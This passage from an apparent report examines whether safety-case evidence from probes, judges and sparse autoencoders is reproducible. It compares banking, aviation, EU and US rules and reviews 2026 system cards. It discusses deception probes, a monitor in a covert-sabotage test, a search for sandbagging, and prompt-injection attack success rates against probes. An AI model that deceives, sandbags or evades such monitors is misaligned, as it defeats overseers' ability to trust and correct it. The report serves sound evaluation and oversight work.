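This list is an inference from the studies above, not an existing rule. A file should also record why a published number changed. On the day OpenAI launched its model Astra, it changed the hallucination rate in the announcement from 4.2% to 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). The same edit lowered the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes. Because both rates fell together, it seems more likely that the measurement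 changed than that the models did, but an outsider would need a record of the old and new methods to check.

### When a vendor retires the judge

If the judge runs on a vendor's servers, the developer can freeze everything except the judge model. Once the vendor withdraws that model, nobody outside the vendor can rerun the evaluation. If the developer commits in a safety case to testing every future model with whatever judge is then available, the claim is about the judging procedure, and one judge's error rates can't support it.

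Before the old judge becomes unavailable, the developer should run both judges on the same human-labelled examples. Guides from LangChain and Microsoft, which Fiedler cites, recommend rerunning the evaluation on the same labelled data when the judge changes. Using the same examples makes small differences much easier to detect. Suppose the old judge flags 20 of 1,000 harmless transcripts and the new one flags 30. The increase is very unlikely to be due to chance if the new judge flags the same 20 and ten more ($p \approx 0.002$), but it could easily be due to chance if the two judges have no flags in common ($p \approx 0.2$). With separate examples for each judge, the developer would need about 3,800 harmless transcripts per judge for an 80% chance of detecting this fall in specificity, from 0.98 to 0.97.

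The new judge should then regrade the stored transcripts of earlier models, so that comparisons over time use the same judge. The developer should also measure the judge's error rates for each of those models. It shouldn't assume that a more capable replacement will be a better judge, because some leading models scored close to chance in *TASTE*.

A judge that the developer hosts itself avoids the problem, because no vendor can withdraw the weights. *aipsy-judge* (2026) proposes a small specialised judge of this kind for psychological safety, corrected by psychologists. The researchers planned to compare it with vendors' models, including a preview version of a Google model, but that model's limit of about 8.5 requests per minute made it impractical, so they switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash before collecting any data. Switching halfway through would have mixed two judges with different error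 rates in one result.

If the old judge is no longer available, its verdicts are still usable as long as the developer kept them with the transcripts. People can label a sample of those transcripts and compare their labels with the stored verdicts to calculate the old judge's sensitivity and specificity. That is enough to correct the old rate, but the developer still can't apply the old judge to a new model.

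## What does model risk practice in banks require?

Banks also depend on models that a vendor can withdraw, and their supervisors have published guidance on this and related problems. Supervisors generally expect a bank to list its models, rate how much damage each could do, and have people other than the developers test them. The UK supervisor also expects documentation detailed enough for an outside expert to replicate a model. The European Central Bank goes furthest on randomness in training, but it does not appear to specify a number of training runs, and the US, UK and Canadian supervisors don't either.

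### How banks manage model risk

Many of the basic ideas appear in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. The guidance is usually called SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve letter that introduced it. It defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A probe would fit this definition because it turns activations into a score. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model.

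A bank starts with an inventory of the models it uses, is developing or has recently retired. Each entry lists the model's purpose, its inputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it and the dates of its validation. A variant that needs its own validation gets its own entry. In a similar inventory kept by an AI developer, a probe retrained after a model update would be a new entry.

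The bank then rates each model's materiality, based on what it uses the model for and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A model that helps calculate the bank's capital would normally rank above one that decides who receives a marketing letter. Higher-rated models get more thorough and more frequent checks.

Those checks are called validation, and SR 11-7 divides them into three parts. Validators assess whether the design and data make sense, monitor the model while the bank uses it, and compare its outputs with what actually happened (outcomes analysis).

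The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted model risk practice to provide "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed, objective people that leads to changes. These critics need a reason to look for faults, so their pay and careers should not depend on the model's approval. They also need the technical skill to find faults and enough influence to get them fixed. Developers may do some of the validation, as long as an independent party reviews it critically and carries out further checks.

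### One model through validation

Suppose a bank has lent to 10,000 small businesses and uses a machine learning model to estimate each one's chance of defaulting within a year. The model averages 500 decision trees, each trained on a randomly chosen part of the data. The bank uses the estimates to make lending decisions and calculate its capital, so it gives the model its highest rating. These numbers are invented.

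The validator can carry out the following checks without retraining the model. The first step is to read the documentation and check that the loans in the training data resemble the bank's current ones. The next is process verification, which covers the code, data inputs and reports. The validator can, for example, rerun the frozen model on stored applications and compare the results with those the bank recorded. In sensitivity analysis, the validator makes small changes to the inputs, such as a borrower's revenue, and looks for unexpectedly large jumps in the estimates.

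The validator may then rebuild the model from its documentation. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, calls in its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) for documentation that would allow an independent expert "to replicate any parameter estimation and model results". This does not require anyone to carry out the replication, but trying it is the obvious way to find out whether the documentation is good enough.

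This standard suits older credit models better than the model in the example. Many older models are logistic regressions, which, like linear probes, give practically the same result with any seed. An expert who rebuilds the example's 500 random trees will get the same trees only if the bank recorded its seed. "Replicate" then means what this report calls an exact repeat, and a bank could meet the standard without knowing what any other seed would produce.

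The validator can also compare the model with a challenger, an alternative model for the same task. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects developers to test against available challengers where practicable. A challenger may implement the same theory differently or use another theory. The Federal Reserve and OCC called such comparisons benchmarking and noted that a discrepancy does not prove the bank's model wrong. They also warned banks not to take too much comfort from a close match.

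To check the effect of chance in training, the validator would have to retrain the model with different seeds. Suppose five retrained versions each predict about 200 defaults in total, but 300 of the businesses fall above the lending cut-off in some versions and below it in others. The seed would then have little effect on a capital calculation based on the total, but the lending decisions for those 300 businesses would depend on it.

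A year later, the bank can compare the 200 defaults the model predicted with the 240 that occurred. If the model were correct and defaults were independent, the number of defaults would fall between about 173 and 227 in 95% of years. Real defaults tend to cluster in recessions, so the true range is wider. The validator has to work out whether the model left something out, whether it has another design error, or whether the difference is due to chance.

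SR 11-7 calls this kind of comparison back-testing and requires outcomes from a period that the developers did not use. The Federal Reserve and OCC stated that tests on held-out data are an important part of development but do not replace back-testing. By that standard, testing a probe on 200 held-out deceptive answers is a development test, even if the developer carefully keeps those answers separate from the training data.

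### The 2011 US guidance and its replacement

US banks no longer work under SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). *Model Risk Management* (2026), an OCC bulletin issued the same day, also withdrew the OCC's handbook on the subject.

| | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 |
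|---|---|---|
| Force | Banks should make sure that their policies are consistent with it | No enforceable standards, and no supervisory criticism for non-compliance |
| Banks covered | All that the agencies supervise, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
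| Use before full validation | If data are lacking, for example, provided the bank discloses this and adds other controls | Also for an urgent business need, with suitable controls |
| Sensitivity analysis | Where appropriate, and repeated periodically | Not mentioned |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for people who do not know the model | "Adequate", with no particular reader in mind |

The change in legal force is smaller than it looks, because SR 11-7 was also only guidance. Supervisors can still act if poor model risk management leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law. The changes in content matter more to anyone looking for a precedent.

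The 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC called for documentation detailed enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates", along with its limitations and key assumptions. A reader could understand a model that well without being able to rebuild it. The documentation section of SR 26-2 is two sentences long and describes documentation as helping with continuity, tracking recommendations and exceptions, and fixing problems. Neither version of the guidance mentions seeds or calls for replication of a model. US guidance has therefore never directly supported a retraining requirement, and its indirect support is now weaker.

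The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because they consider it novel and rapidly evolving. A bank's general risk management should still determine the controls on such tools. The exclusion presumably covers a language model that a bank prompts to act as a judge. It is less clear whether it covers a linear probe, which generates nothing itself and so might count as a non-generative model even when it monitors a generative one. The agencies do not discuss this case. The OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

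A developer that cites SR 11-7 as current US practice is therefore relying on a withdrawn document. Its ideas may still be good, and the agencies kept effective challenge and materiality in the new version.

### What other supervisors ask for

| Text | Applies from | On repeating a result | On seeds and stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Prudential Regulation Authority | 17 May 2024 | Documentation must allow an independent expert to replicate parameter estimates and results | Sensitivity tests for stability, but nothing on seeds |
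| Canada: OSFI's *Guideline E-23* | 1 May 2027 | Banks should have repeatable practices for developing models | Monitoring for drift, but nothing on seeds |
| Euro area: ECB guide to internal models | Published July 2025, updated June 2026 | Banks document seeds and data order so that others can replicate the model | Validators challenge the stability of results and the randomness in training |

The UK principles apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The Prudential Regulation Authority amended the principles in April 2026, but its *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) show that it left the replication standard unchanged. In the same amendments, it told these banks to assess their stress-test models against the principles. Under older UK guidance, banks were already expected to document these models well enough for a third party to replicate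 the results in principle, as Lagan points out in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*.

The Prudential Regulation Authority also treats results that are hard to repeat or reproduce as a source of higher model risk. Under its rating system, riskier models get closer validation. A bank with an unstable model may therefore have to do more checking, even though no rule prescribes a number of random seeds.

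OSFI, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, wrote its guideline with AI in mind and will apply it to insurers as well as banks. Under the guideline, banks should have "clear, consistent, and repeatable practices for developing models", covering matters such as documentation and the criteria for choosing a model. This wording applies to the development process and does not require banks to replicate results, since a bank could follow the same procedure every time and still get a different model from each run.

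The ECB has more leverage than the US agencies, because a euro-area bank needs supervisory permission to use its own models to calculate capital requirements. The ECB's guide describes how it intends to judge whether banks meet the conditions for permission, and a July 2025 revision clarified its expectations for machine learning (ECB, 2025).

Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the guide, lists two expectations relevant to seeds. Banks must document details such as seeds and the order of the data, which makes an exact repeat possible. Their internal validators must also challenge training randomness, the choice of hyperparameters and the stability of results, which they could hardly do without retraining the model with other seeds. If the summary is accurate, this second expectation is the closest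 that any of these supervisors comes to requiring replication in the sense used here. The summary gives no number of runs or acceptable spread, so the bank and its supervisor would have to settle both.

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, has taken the opposite approach to the US agencies on scope. It issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, and apply to all financial institutions, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such rules. The requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027. Controls on an AI system's life cycle, where any rule on retraining would most likely appear, take effect a year later.

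### What carries over to AI safety evidence

Independent challenge carries over well to learned artefacts. The team that trained a probe should not make the final decision on whether it is good enough for a safety case, and the reviewer needs the authority to delay a release. Finding a competent reviewer may be the hardest part, because the few people who can criticise a sparse autoencoder expertly may work on the team that built it. SR 11-7 lets developers do some of the validation work if an independent party reviews it, which seems a reasonable compromise here.

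Materiality applies to safety cases too, since a probe that can block a release deserves more scrutiny than one a researcher uses to explore ideas. Banks also have to assess their models together, because a shared assumption or dataset can make several fail at once, and safety cases need the same check. Suppose a developer relies on a probe and a trained judge, and the same language model labelled the training data for both. If that model tends to miss one kind of deception, both tools may miss it, and their agreement would not be independent evidence.

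Developers can apply banks' treatment of vendor models to judges that run on someone else's servers. The Federal Reserve and OCC held vendor models to the same principles as a bank's own. The vendor had to explain how it developed the model and where the model might fail, and the bank still had to validate its own use of it. If the vendor would not reveal its code, the bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. A developer could test a judge's sensitivity by rewording the prompt and swapping the order of the responses, and benchmark it by comparing its verdicts with those of other judges and of people.

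The same principle applies to artefacts a developer downloads. For instance, anyone who wanted to use several Gemma Scope autoencoders as independent replications would have needed to ask Google DeepMind about their seeds.

The 2011 guidance also advised banks to plan for the loss of a vendor model, but SR 26-2 does not repeat this. OSFI expects contingency plans for any model that becomes unavailable and wants banks to keep retired models for a time as a benchmark or fallback. To do the same with a vendor's judge, a developer would need a contract requiring the vendor to keep the old version available, at least until the developer has tested the replacement.

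### Where the analogy fails

Outcomes analysis is much harder to transfer. In banks, one year of ordinary trading can expose a seriously wrong model. Banks often estimate a trading loss that they expect to exceed on only 1% of days. In a year of 250 trading days, a correct model would produce about 2.5 such days on average. Eight such days would give the bank good reason to doubt its model, because a correct one would produce eight or more in only about 0.4% of years, assuming that the days are independent.

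Safety cases for frontier AI can concern events that nobody has ever observed. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a limit of one in ten million on the yearly chance of a mass-casualty event. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence from an event-free record alone would take about 30 million years. The developer therefore has to argue from the system's abilities and safeguards, and much of the evidence about those comes from tests that bankers would class as development work.

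Everyday misbehaviour is more common, but a developer usually has no sign that a probe has missed a deceptive answer, whereas a bank knows when a borrower defaults. In the earlier example, one answer in a thousand is deceptive and the probe catches 95% of these, so staff would have to read about 20,000 unflagged answers to find one miss. False alarms are far easier to count, because staff look at the flagged answers anyway. A developer can therefore back-test the false alarm rate in normal use, but probably not the catch rate.

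Banks have a similar problem because they do not find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. But they do observe the loans they made, which are the ones that can cost them money. A developer using a probe is worse off, because the answers the developer cannot check are the ones that may do harm.

SR 11-7 allowed for models that a bank could not back-test. For these, the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted the bank to examine the model's limitations more closely and make sure senior managers knew about them. The bank could also restrict how it used the model or supplement it with other methods. By the same reasoning, a probe should not be the only safeguard against deception if nobody can check its catch rate in use.

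The 2011 guidance also let banks hold extra capital against losses from faulty models, which works because those losses are financial. An AI developer could set aside money to compensate some victims of an accident, but this would not prevent the deaths that a safety case like Buhl and colleagues' is about.

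## What do aviation guidance and AI law require?

European aviation guidance comes close to requiring replication, because it calls for evidence that a training process is reproducible. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires reproducibility, but defines it so narrowly that a developer can comply by rerunning a frozen artefact. The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to keep records of training and testing, but not to repeat either. None of the three specifies a number of training runs.

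### What EASA expects of a training process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and their equipment. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, lists objectives for companies seeking approval for systems that assist people or work alongside them, such as one that guides pilots visually during landing. The foreword describes these as a first set of objectives and not yet definitive guidance, but EASA can refer to them when it certifies a particular product.

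Before training starts, the applicant has to write down how it will choose the starting weights, which hardware and software it will use, and how much bias, variance and instability it will accept (Objective LM-02). The applicant sets these limits itself, and EASA does not suggest any values.

Objective LM-07-SL then requires the applicant to "provide evidence of the reproducibility of the model training process". EASA ties reproducibility to the trade-off between bias and variance. Let $\hat f_D(x)$ be the output of a model trained on dataset $D$, $\bar f(x)$ the average output over many such datasets, and $f(x)$ the correct output. The expected squared error is then

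$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat f_D(x)-f(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\bar f(x)-f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias squared}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat f_D(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

A very flexible model can fit noise in its training data, so training on a new sample can produce a noticeably different model. EASA therefore advises applicants to choose a model family complex enough for the task but not so complex that this variance becomes high.

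EASA suggests estimating the variance with held-out data, cross-validation or resampling methods such as the bootstrap, which draws a new training set at random from the old one. Cross-validation and the bootstrap are forms of replication because both involve training several models on different selections of data. Testing a single model on held-out data does not measure variance between models, so an applicant that used only this method would have little evidence of reproducibility.

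Cross-validation also tends to understate how much a new dataset would change the model. If a team splits 4,000 answers into ten parts, each probe trains on 3,600 answers and shares 3,200 of them with any other probe. But changing the data should expose most of the variation that a new seed would cause in a multi-layer network, since Summers and Dinneen found that even a one-bit change to a starting weight could cause such variation.

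Objective LM-08 makes the measurement less clear. It requires the selected model to meet the applicant's limits, but measures variance as the statistical variance of the "in-sample error", the error on the training data. There are two ways to read this:

- If it means the variance across training examples, one model is enough, and the result is uninformative for a classifier. A probe that gets 5% of its training examples wrong has a variance of $0.05 \times 0.95$, or 0.0475, whatever another training run would have produced.
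- If it means the variance across retrained models, the applicant has to retrain. But networks that fit their training data almost perfectly will all have errors near zero, even if they disagree widely on new inputs.

An applicant would learn more by comparing retrained models on validation data, which is where EASA wants the variance measured for LM-07-SL.

### Random starting weights are an optional topic

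EASA's Objective LM-11 requires "an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms". The suggested analysis starts with changes to the training data, such as replaced examples, added noise and labelling errors. EASA says "other sources may also be considered such as random initialisation of the model", along with the optimisation method and hyperparameter tuning. Because these other sources are optional, an applicant could submit an analysis that never changes the random seed.

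That emphasis suits linear probes, which depend heavily on the training texts and hardly at all on the starting weights. It is a poor fit for sparse autoencoders, because their features can change when only the random seed is different.

EASA also writes that "managing the effects" of such changes helps demonstrate that the learning process is repeatable. Fixing the seed makes exact repeats possible, but it only hides the effect of random starting weights. I therefore think a stability analysis should include runs with other seeds wherever the starting weights can matter, even though an applicant might read EASA's wording as permission to fix the seed and do nothing more.

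LM-11 is easy to confuse with LM-12, which concerns the stability of the finished model. For LM-12, the applicant disturbs the inputs of one frozen model, for example with sensor noise, and checks that its outputs don't change too much. A probe could easily pass this test even if retraining would produce a very different one.

### A guarantee that covers every seed

Aviation guidance also includes an idea that would, if it worked well, make many training runs unnecessary. Objective LM-04 calls for a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on the gap $G$ between a model's error in training and its error in use. One of the bounds that EASA gives holds with probability $1-\delta$ over random training sets of size $n$:

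$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{VC}}\,\log(2n/d_{\text{VC}}) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $d_{\text{VC}}$, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures the flexibility of the family of models. Bounds of this type apply to every model in the family at once, so they hold for whichever model training produces, regardless of the seed.

The limits are usually too loose to be useful. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and an offset has a dimension of 4,097. With 4,000 training answers and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula allows a gap of 83 percentage points, and with a million answers it still allows 16. EASA concedes that a useful limit for a neural network would often require far more training data than an applicant could reasonably collect.

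As an alternative, EASA accepts bounds from the testing phase that do not depend on the model's complexity. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard example, gives 95% confidence that a frozen probe's true error is at most 2.7 points above its error on 2,000 fresh answers. This is far more useful than a complexity-based bound, but it covers only the file containing the tested probe, not every probe the applicant's method could produce.

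### Would these objectives cover a safety probe?

EASA wrote the objectives for machine learning inside aviation systems, not for tools that gather evidence about another model, so its treatment of tools is the closer precedent for AI safety. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) proposed that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without such a check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

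Under that rule, a developer that uses a sparse autoencoder to suggest hypotheses, then confirms each one by other methods, would need little evidence about the autoencoder itself. A developer that cites a search that found nothing would need much more, because nobody can verify findings the search missed. The rule doesn't cover seeds, but it does require more evidence for claims of absence, where retraining matters most.

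The objectives would also fit some artefacts better than others. The "SL" in LM-07-SL stands for supervised learning, so the objective covers models trained on labelled data. An SAE is trained on unlabelled activations and would fall outside it, although LM-11 would still apply. For now, EASA restricts unsupervised learning to components at a low assurance level, partly because applicants may find it harder to establish generalisation bounds for models trained this way. An AI developer that borrowed only the reproducibility objective would miss this restriction and would not cover SAEs, the artefact with the least reproducible results.

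*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) shows how an applicant might respond to the two objectives. It presents an algorithm that uses recorded data to determine the conditions in which an aviation system should operate. The algorithm has no random starting weights or random optimisation, so the same documented inputs always produce the same result. The paper presents this as evidence for LM-07-SL, but only for the algorithm, not for the training of any separate AI model. For LM-11, it states that getting the same result from identical inputs doesn't prove stability when labels are wrong or conditions change.

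The algorithm still needs a seed because it sets aside random records to choose its threshold. A different seed could move the threshold and put borderline conditions on the other side of it. Similarly, a linear probe still depends on its training texts and the prompts used to set its threshold.

### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA has not yet turned these objectives into binding requirements. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it says proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation was due to last three months, but EASA's consultation list gives a closing date of 10 March 2026. EASA still described the notice as a proposal in September.

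The terms of reference for the rulemaking name Issue 02 as its basis, so requirements on reproducibility and stability will probably survive in some form, but their wording could still change. An applicant should not cite LM-07-SL or LM-11 as if they were already part of the new specifications. EASA also planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each field of aviation, but its consultation list did not include one as of late July.

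EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a person present. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* maps LM-07-SL to two objectives in the proposed issue, S-LM-04 and SU-LM-05, and maps LM-11 to SU-LM-05 as well. The letters S and U presumably stand for supervised and unsupervised learning. If so, part of the reproducibility objective may now extend to models trained on unlabelled data, which would close the gap for tools like SAEs.

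The European body EUROCAE and SAE International are writing an industry standard that may provide more detail, and EASA expects to draw on it for ways to meet the objectives. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that the standard was still a draft in October 2026, with publication targeted for 31 December. The standard will initially cover supervised learning that ends before the system enters service.

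### What "reproducibility" means in the EU's code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, applies much more directly to frontier developers. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models, which the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Appendix 3.1 requires signatories to conduct model evaluations with high scientific and technical rigour, and in particular ensure internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

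Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols. Until a harmonised standard exists, following the code is one way to demonstrate compliance. Providers that do not sign must show by other means that they comply.

The code's glossary defines reproducibility as the ability to obtain consistent evaluation results with the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions. As evidence, a signatory can, for example, offer an independent party's successful reproduction or give the EU's AI Office secure access to its evaluation data, code and documentation.

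Under this definition, the outsider reruns the seed-7 probe, and a result of 189 instead of 190 because of a different batch size would presumably still be consistent. Seed 8's weaker result would not affect compliance, because the outsider never has to train a probe.

The answer could change if the evaluation script trains the probe, because each run would then produce a new one. If the script fixes the seed, the outsider tries to reproduce the original probe exactly. Otherwise the seed differs between runs, and "consistent results" would require the method to be stable across seeds. A fully trained linear probe would meet that requirement, but a search through the features of a freshly trained SAE might not.

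Two developers could therefore do the same science and face different tests, depending on whether they store the trained artefact or the instructions for making it. It would be odd if a developer could meet a scientific standard just by saving a file. The definition makes sense as a check on the reported test, but it can't support a claim about procedure or content.

### Does internal validity require retraining?

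The glossary defines internal validity as the extent to which an evaluation's results are true in the tested setting and free of methodological shortcomings. Its examples of evidence include large enough samples, statistical power, control of confounding variables, and separation of test data from training data. They also include rerunning evaluations several times under different conditions and in different environments, varying individual parts such as the strength of prompts and safeguards.

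A probe or judge is arguably an individual part of an evaluation, so retraining it with a new seed would be one way to vary that part. This reading is natural for a judge, because replacing the judge is like replacing any other part of the test. It also fits the purpose of internal validity. Suppose a developer reports that its model represents deception with a certain SAE feature, but the feature appears in only one of four training runs. The finding may then reflect chance in the method, the kind of shortcoming the definition is meant to exclude.

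A developer could reply that prompts and safeguards are conditions around a measuring tool, and that the text refers to rerunning evaluations, not retraining. The examples are also only illustrations, so a signatory that provides large samples and controls for confounders could claim to have shown internal validity without varying conditions as the text suggests.

I think the developer's reply is strong enough to show that the code does not impose a general duty to retrain, but the duty to avoid methodological shortcomings still applies. The AI Office would have good grounds to question a content claim that rests on one training run of an unstable method, and several replications would be an obvious answer. It would have little reason to raise the same question about a file claim for a probe with a fresh, adequate test.

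A developer could also retrain to assess external validity, which is whether evaluation results are a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test environment. The code does not mention comparing retrained probes on unfamiliar conversations, but the results would be relevant evidence.

### Training and test records for high-risk systems

The AI Act's documentation duties for high-risk systems cover AI in areas such as recruitment and credit. Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system complies with the law, and Annex IV sets out its minimum contents.

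For training, the provider has to describe its methods, main design choices and computing resources. It also has to describe the training data, including where they came from and how it selected, cleaned and labelled them. If it used pre-trained systems or tools from other companies, it has to explain how. That probably covers a reward model used to train the system.

Annex IV requires the provider to document its test procedures, the main characteristics of the validation and test data, and the metrics. The provider must also include test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. An authority that reruns a test can compare its result with those records.

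Annex IV does not mention seeds, and a description of the training method could satisfy it without being detailed enough to repeat the training exactly. The ECB is more specific and expects banks to document seeds and data order. Article 74 gives authorities access to the training, validation and test data as well as the documentation and, under stricter conditions, to the source code. An authority might therefore be able to retrain a model during an investigation, but the provider doesn't have to retrain it for the file.

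The Act comes closest to a procedure claim when the provider plans changes in advance. Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of how the system will continue to comply, with test reports that cover them. A system that keeps learning after release can then change within those limits without a new conformity assessment. This means the file has to contain evidence for versions that do not exist yet. EASA avoids this problem by not accepting systems that learn during operation.

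These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and in August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). When the European Commission proposed a delay, it cited a lack of harmonised standards and guidance, and member states' slowness in designating authorities.

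The missing standards could still add requirements on retraining. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) proposes that providers maintain an assurance case, essentially a safety case, and update it whenever they retrain a model. The provider would decide in advance which changes are large enough to require a new evaluation. This would stop a provider from reusing an old test score without thought, but the provider would still evaluate only the new version, not several models trained with other seeds.

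### US guidance on retraining and repeatability

US medical device guidance deals more directly with planned retraining. In December 2024, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer get certain future updates to an AI-enabled device authorised in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, assesses their risks and benefits, and includes a protocol for making them. For an update that involves retraining, the protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the tests and the release procedure.

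The manufacturer tests each new version against criteria it set in the plan. If the version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. The scheme thus relies on a new file claim for every version. A developer that retrains its probe after every model update could do the same.

The developer would also need a rule for handling failures. Suppose each retrained probe falls slightly short of the required standard but has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the developer retrains up to five times and releases the first probe that passes, it has a 41% chance of releasing a substandard one. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, and the developer should use fresh test answers for each one and record every failure.

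NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide for US organisations, also mentions repeatability. The intended outcome of its measurement stage is objective, repeatable or scalable processes for testing and validation. This wording supports rerunning the tests, but does not indicate that an organisation should retrain the tools used in them.

### Each text compared

"None specified" means that the text requires no particular kind of repetition, even if the records it requires would help someone carry one out.

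| Text | Legal force in December 2026 | Repetition it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, LM-07-SL | Guidance that EASA can use in a certification project | Replication with other samples of data, if the applicant uses cross-validation or resampling |
| EASA Concept Paper, LM-11 | Same as above | Analysis of changes to the training data, with replication using new seeds as an option |
| EASA Notice 2025-07 | Proposal, not in force | Undecided until EASA adopts the final specifications |
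| EU code of practice, reproducibility | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with binding duties | Rerun |
| EU code of practice, internal validity | Same as above | Reruns under varied conditions as one form of evidence; replication fits but is not named |
| EU AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Binding law that applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | None specified |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Non-binding guidance, although a manufacturer must follow its authorised plan to use it | A new test of each retrained version |
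| NIST *AI Risk Management Framework* | Voluntary | Rerun, by implication |

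## What do developers and auditors report today?

In system cards from September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI often give test sizes and confidence intervals for results that rely on probes or judges. In the passages compared below, neither company states how many times it trained the probe or judge, or how much the results varied between training runs. No rule requires them to report this. The omission hardly matters for some of the results, but it matters more for claims about what a model knows or intends.

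### Two system cards from September 2026

The table covers seven passages drawn from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model with different safeguards) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). "Not stated" means the developer does not give the information alongside the result, though it may appear elsewhere in the card or in a private file.

| Result and artefact | Training runs | Spread | Selection rule | Version | Outside check |
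|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: probes that detect prompt injection | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic: behavioural audit by two investigator models | Not stated | 95% interval over about 4,100 investigations | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic: monitor in a test of covert sabotage | None, because the monitor is a prompted model | 95% interval | Most successful attack prompt for each model | Claude Opus 4.8, with the prompt that monitors internal traffic | Not stated |
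| Anthropic: natural language autoencoder | Not stated | Not stated | Transcripts that monitoring had flagged | Activations from an early snapshot of the model | Human review, but no outsider mentioned |
| Anthropic: grader in a search for sandbagging | Not stated | Not stated | 800 random transcripts | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI: grader for difficult safety prompts | Not stated | "Some variation" | Cases that existing models handled badly | Not stated, but graders change over time | Not stated |
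| OpenAI: attacker models in jailbreak tests | Not stated | 95% interval | Half the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of training | One attacker named, GPT-Red | Not stated |

The table can't show how common these gaps are across the industry. It covers a small sample from two American companies, with nothing from Google, and both companies have since released newer models, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) show.

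A developer may also have done the work without mentioning it in a particular public document. For example, Google DeepMind's researchers trained each probe design with 100 random seeds and reported this in a research paper.

### Which gaps matter

The missing training runs matter least for the prompt injection probes. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in, say, a web page or a file, meant to make an AI agent work for an attacker. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, 56.87% of attempts succeeded without the probes and 12.80% with them. This result is a file claim, so checking it doesn't require retraining.

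A confidence interval would be more useful here. If all 8,000 attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the 12.80% would run from about 12.1% to 13.5%. If every attempt in a scenario had the same outcome, it would run from about 6% to 26%. For new scenarios of the same kind, the right interval is between these two, since 36 of the 40 scenarios had at least one successful attack.

Without the probes, the result also depended on another learned artefact, a classifier for cyber-related content that diverted about 64% of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the attacks succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so all the successful attacks were on the older model, where they therefore worked about 89% of the time. If a retrained classifier had diverted 54% of requests instead, the overall success rate would have been about 48%, with no change to either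 language model.

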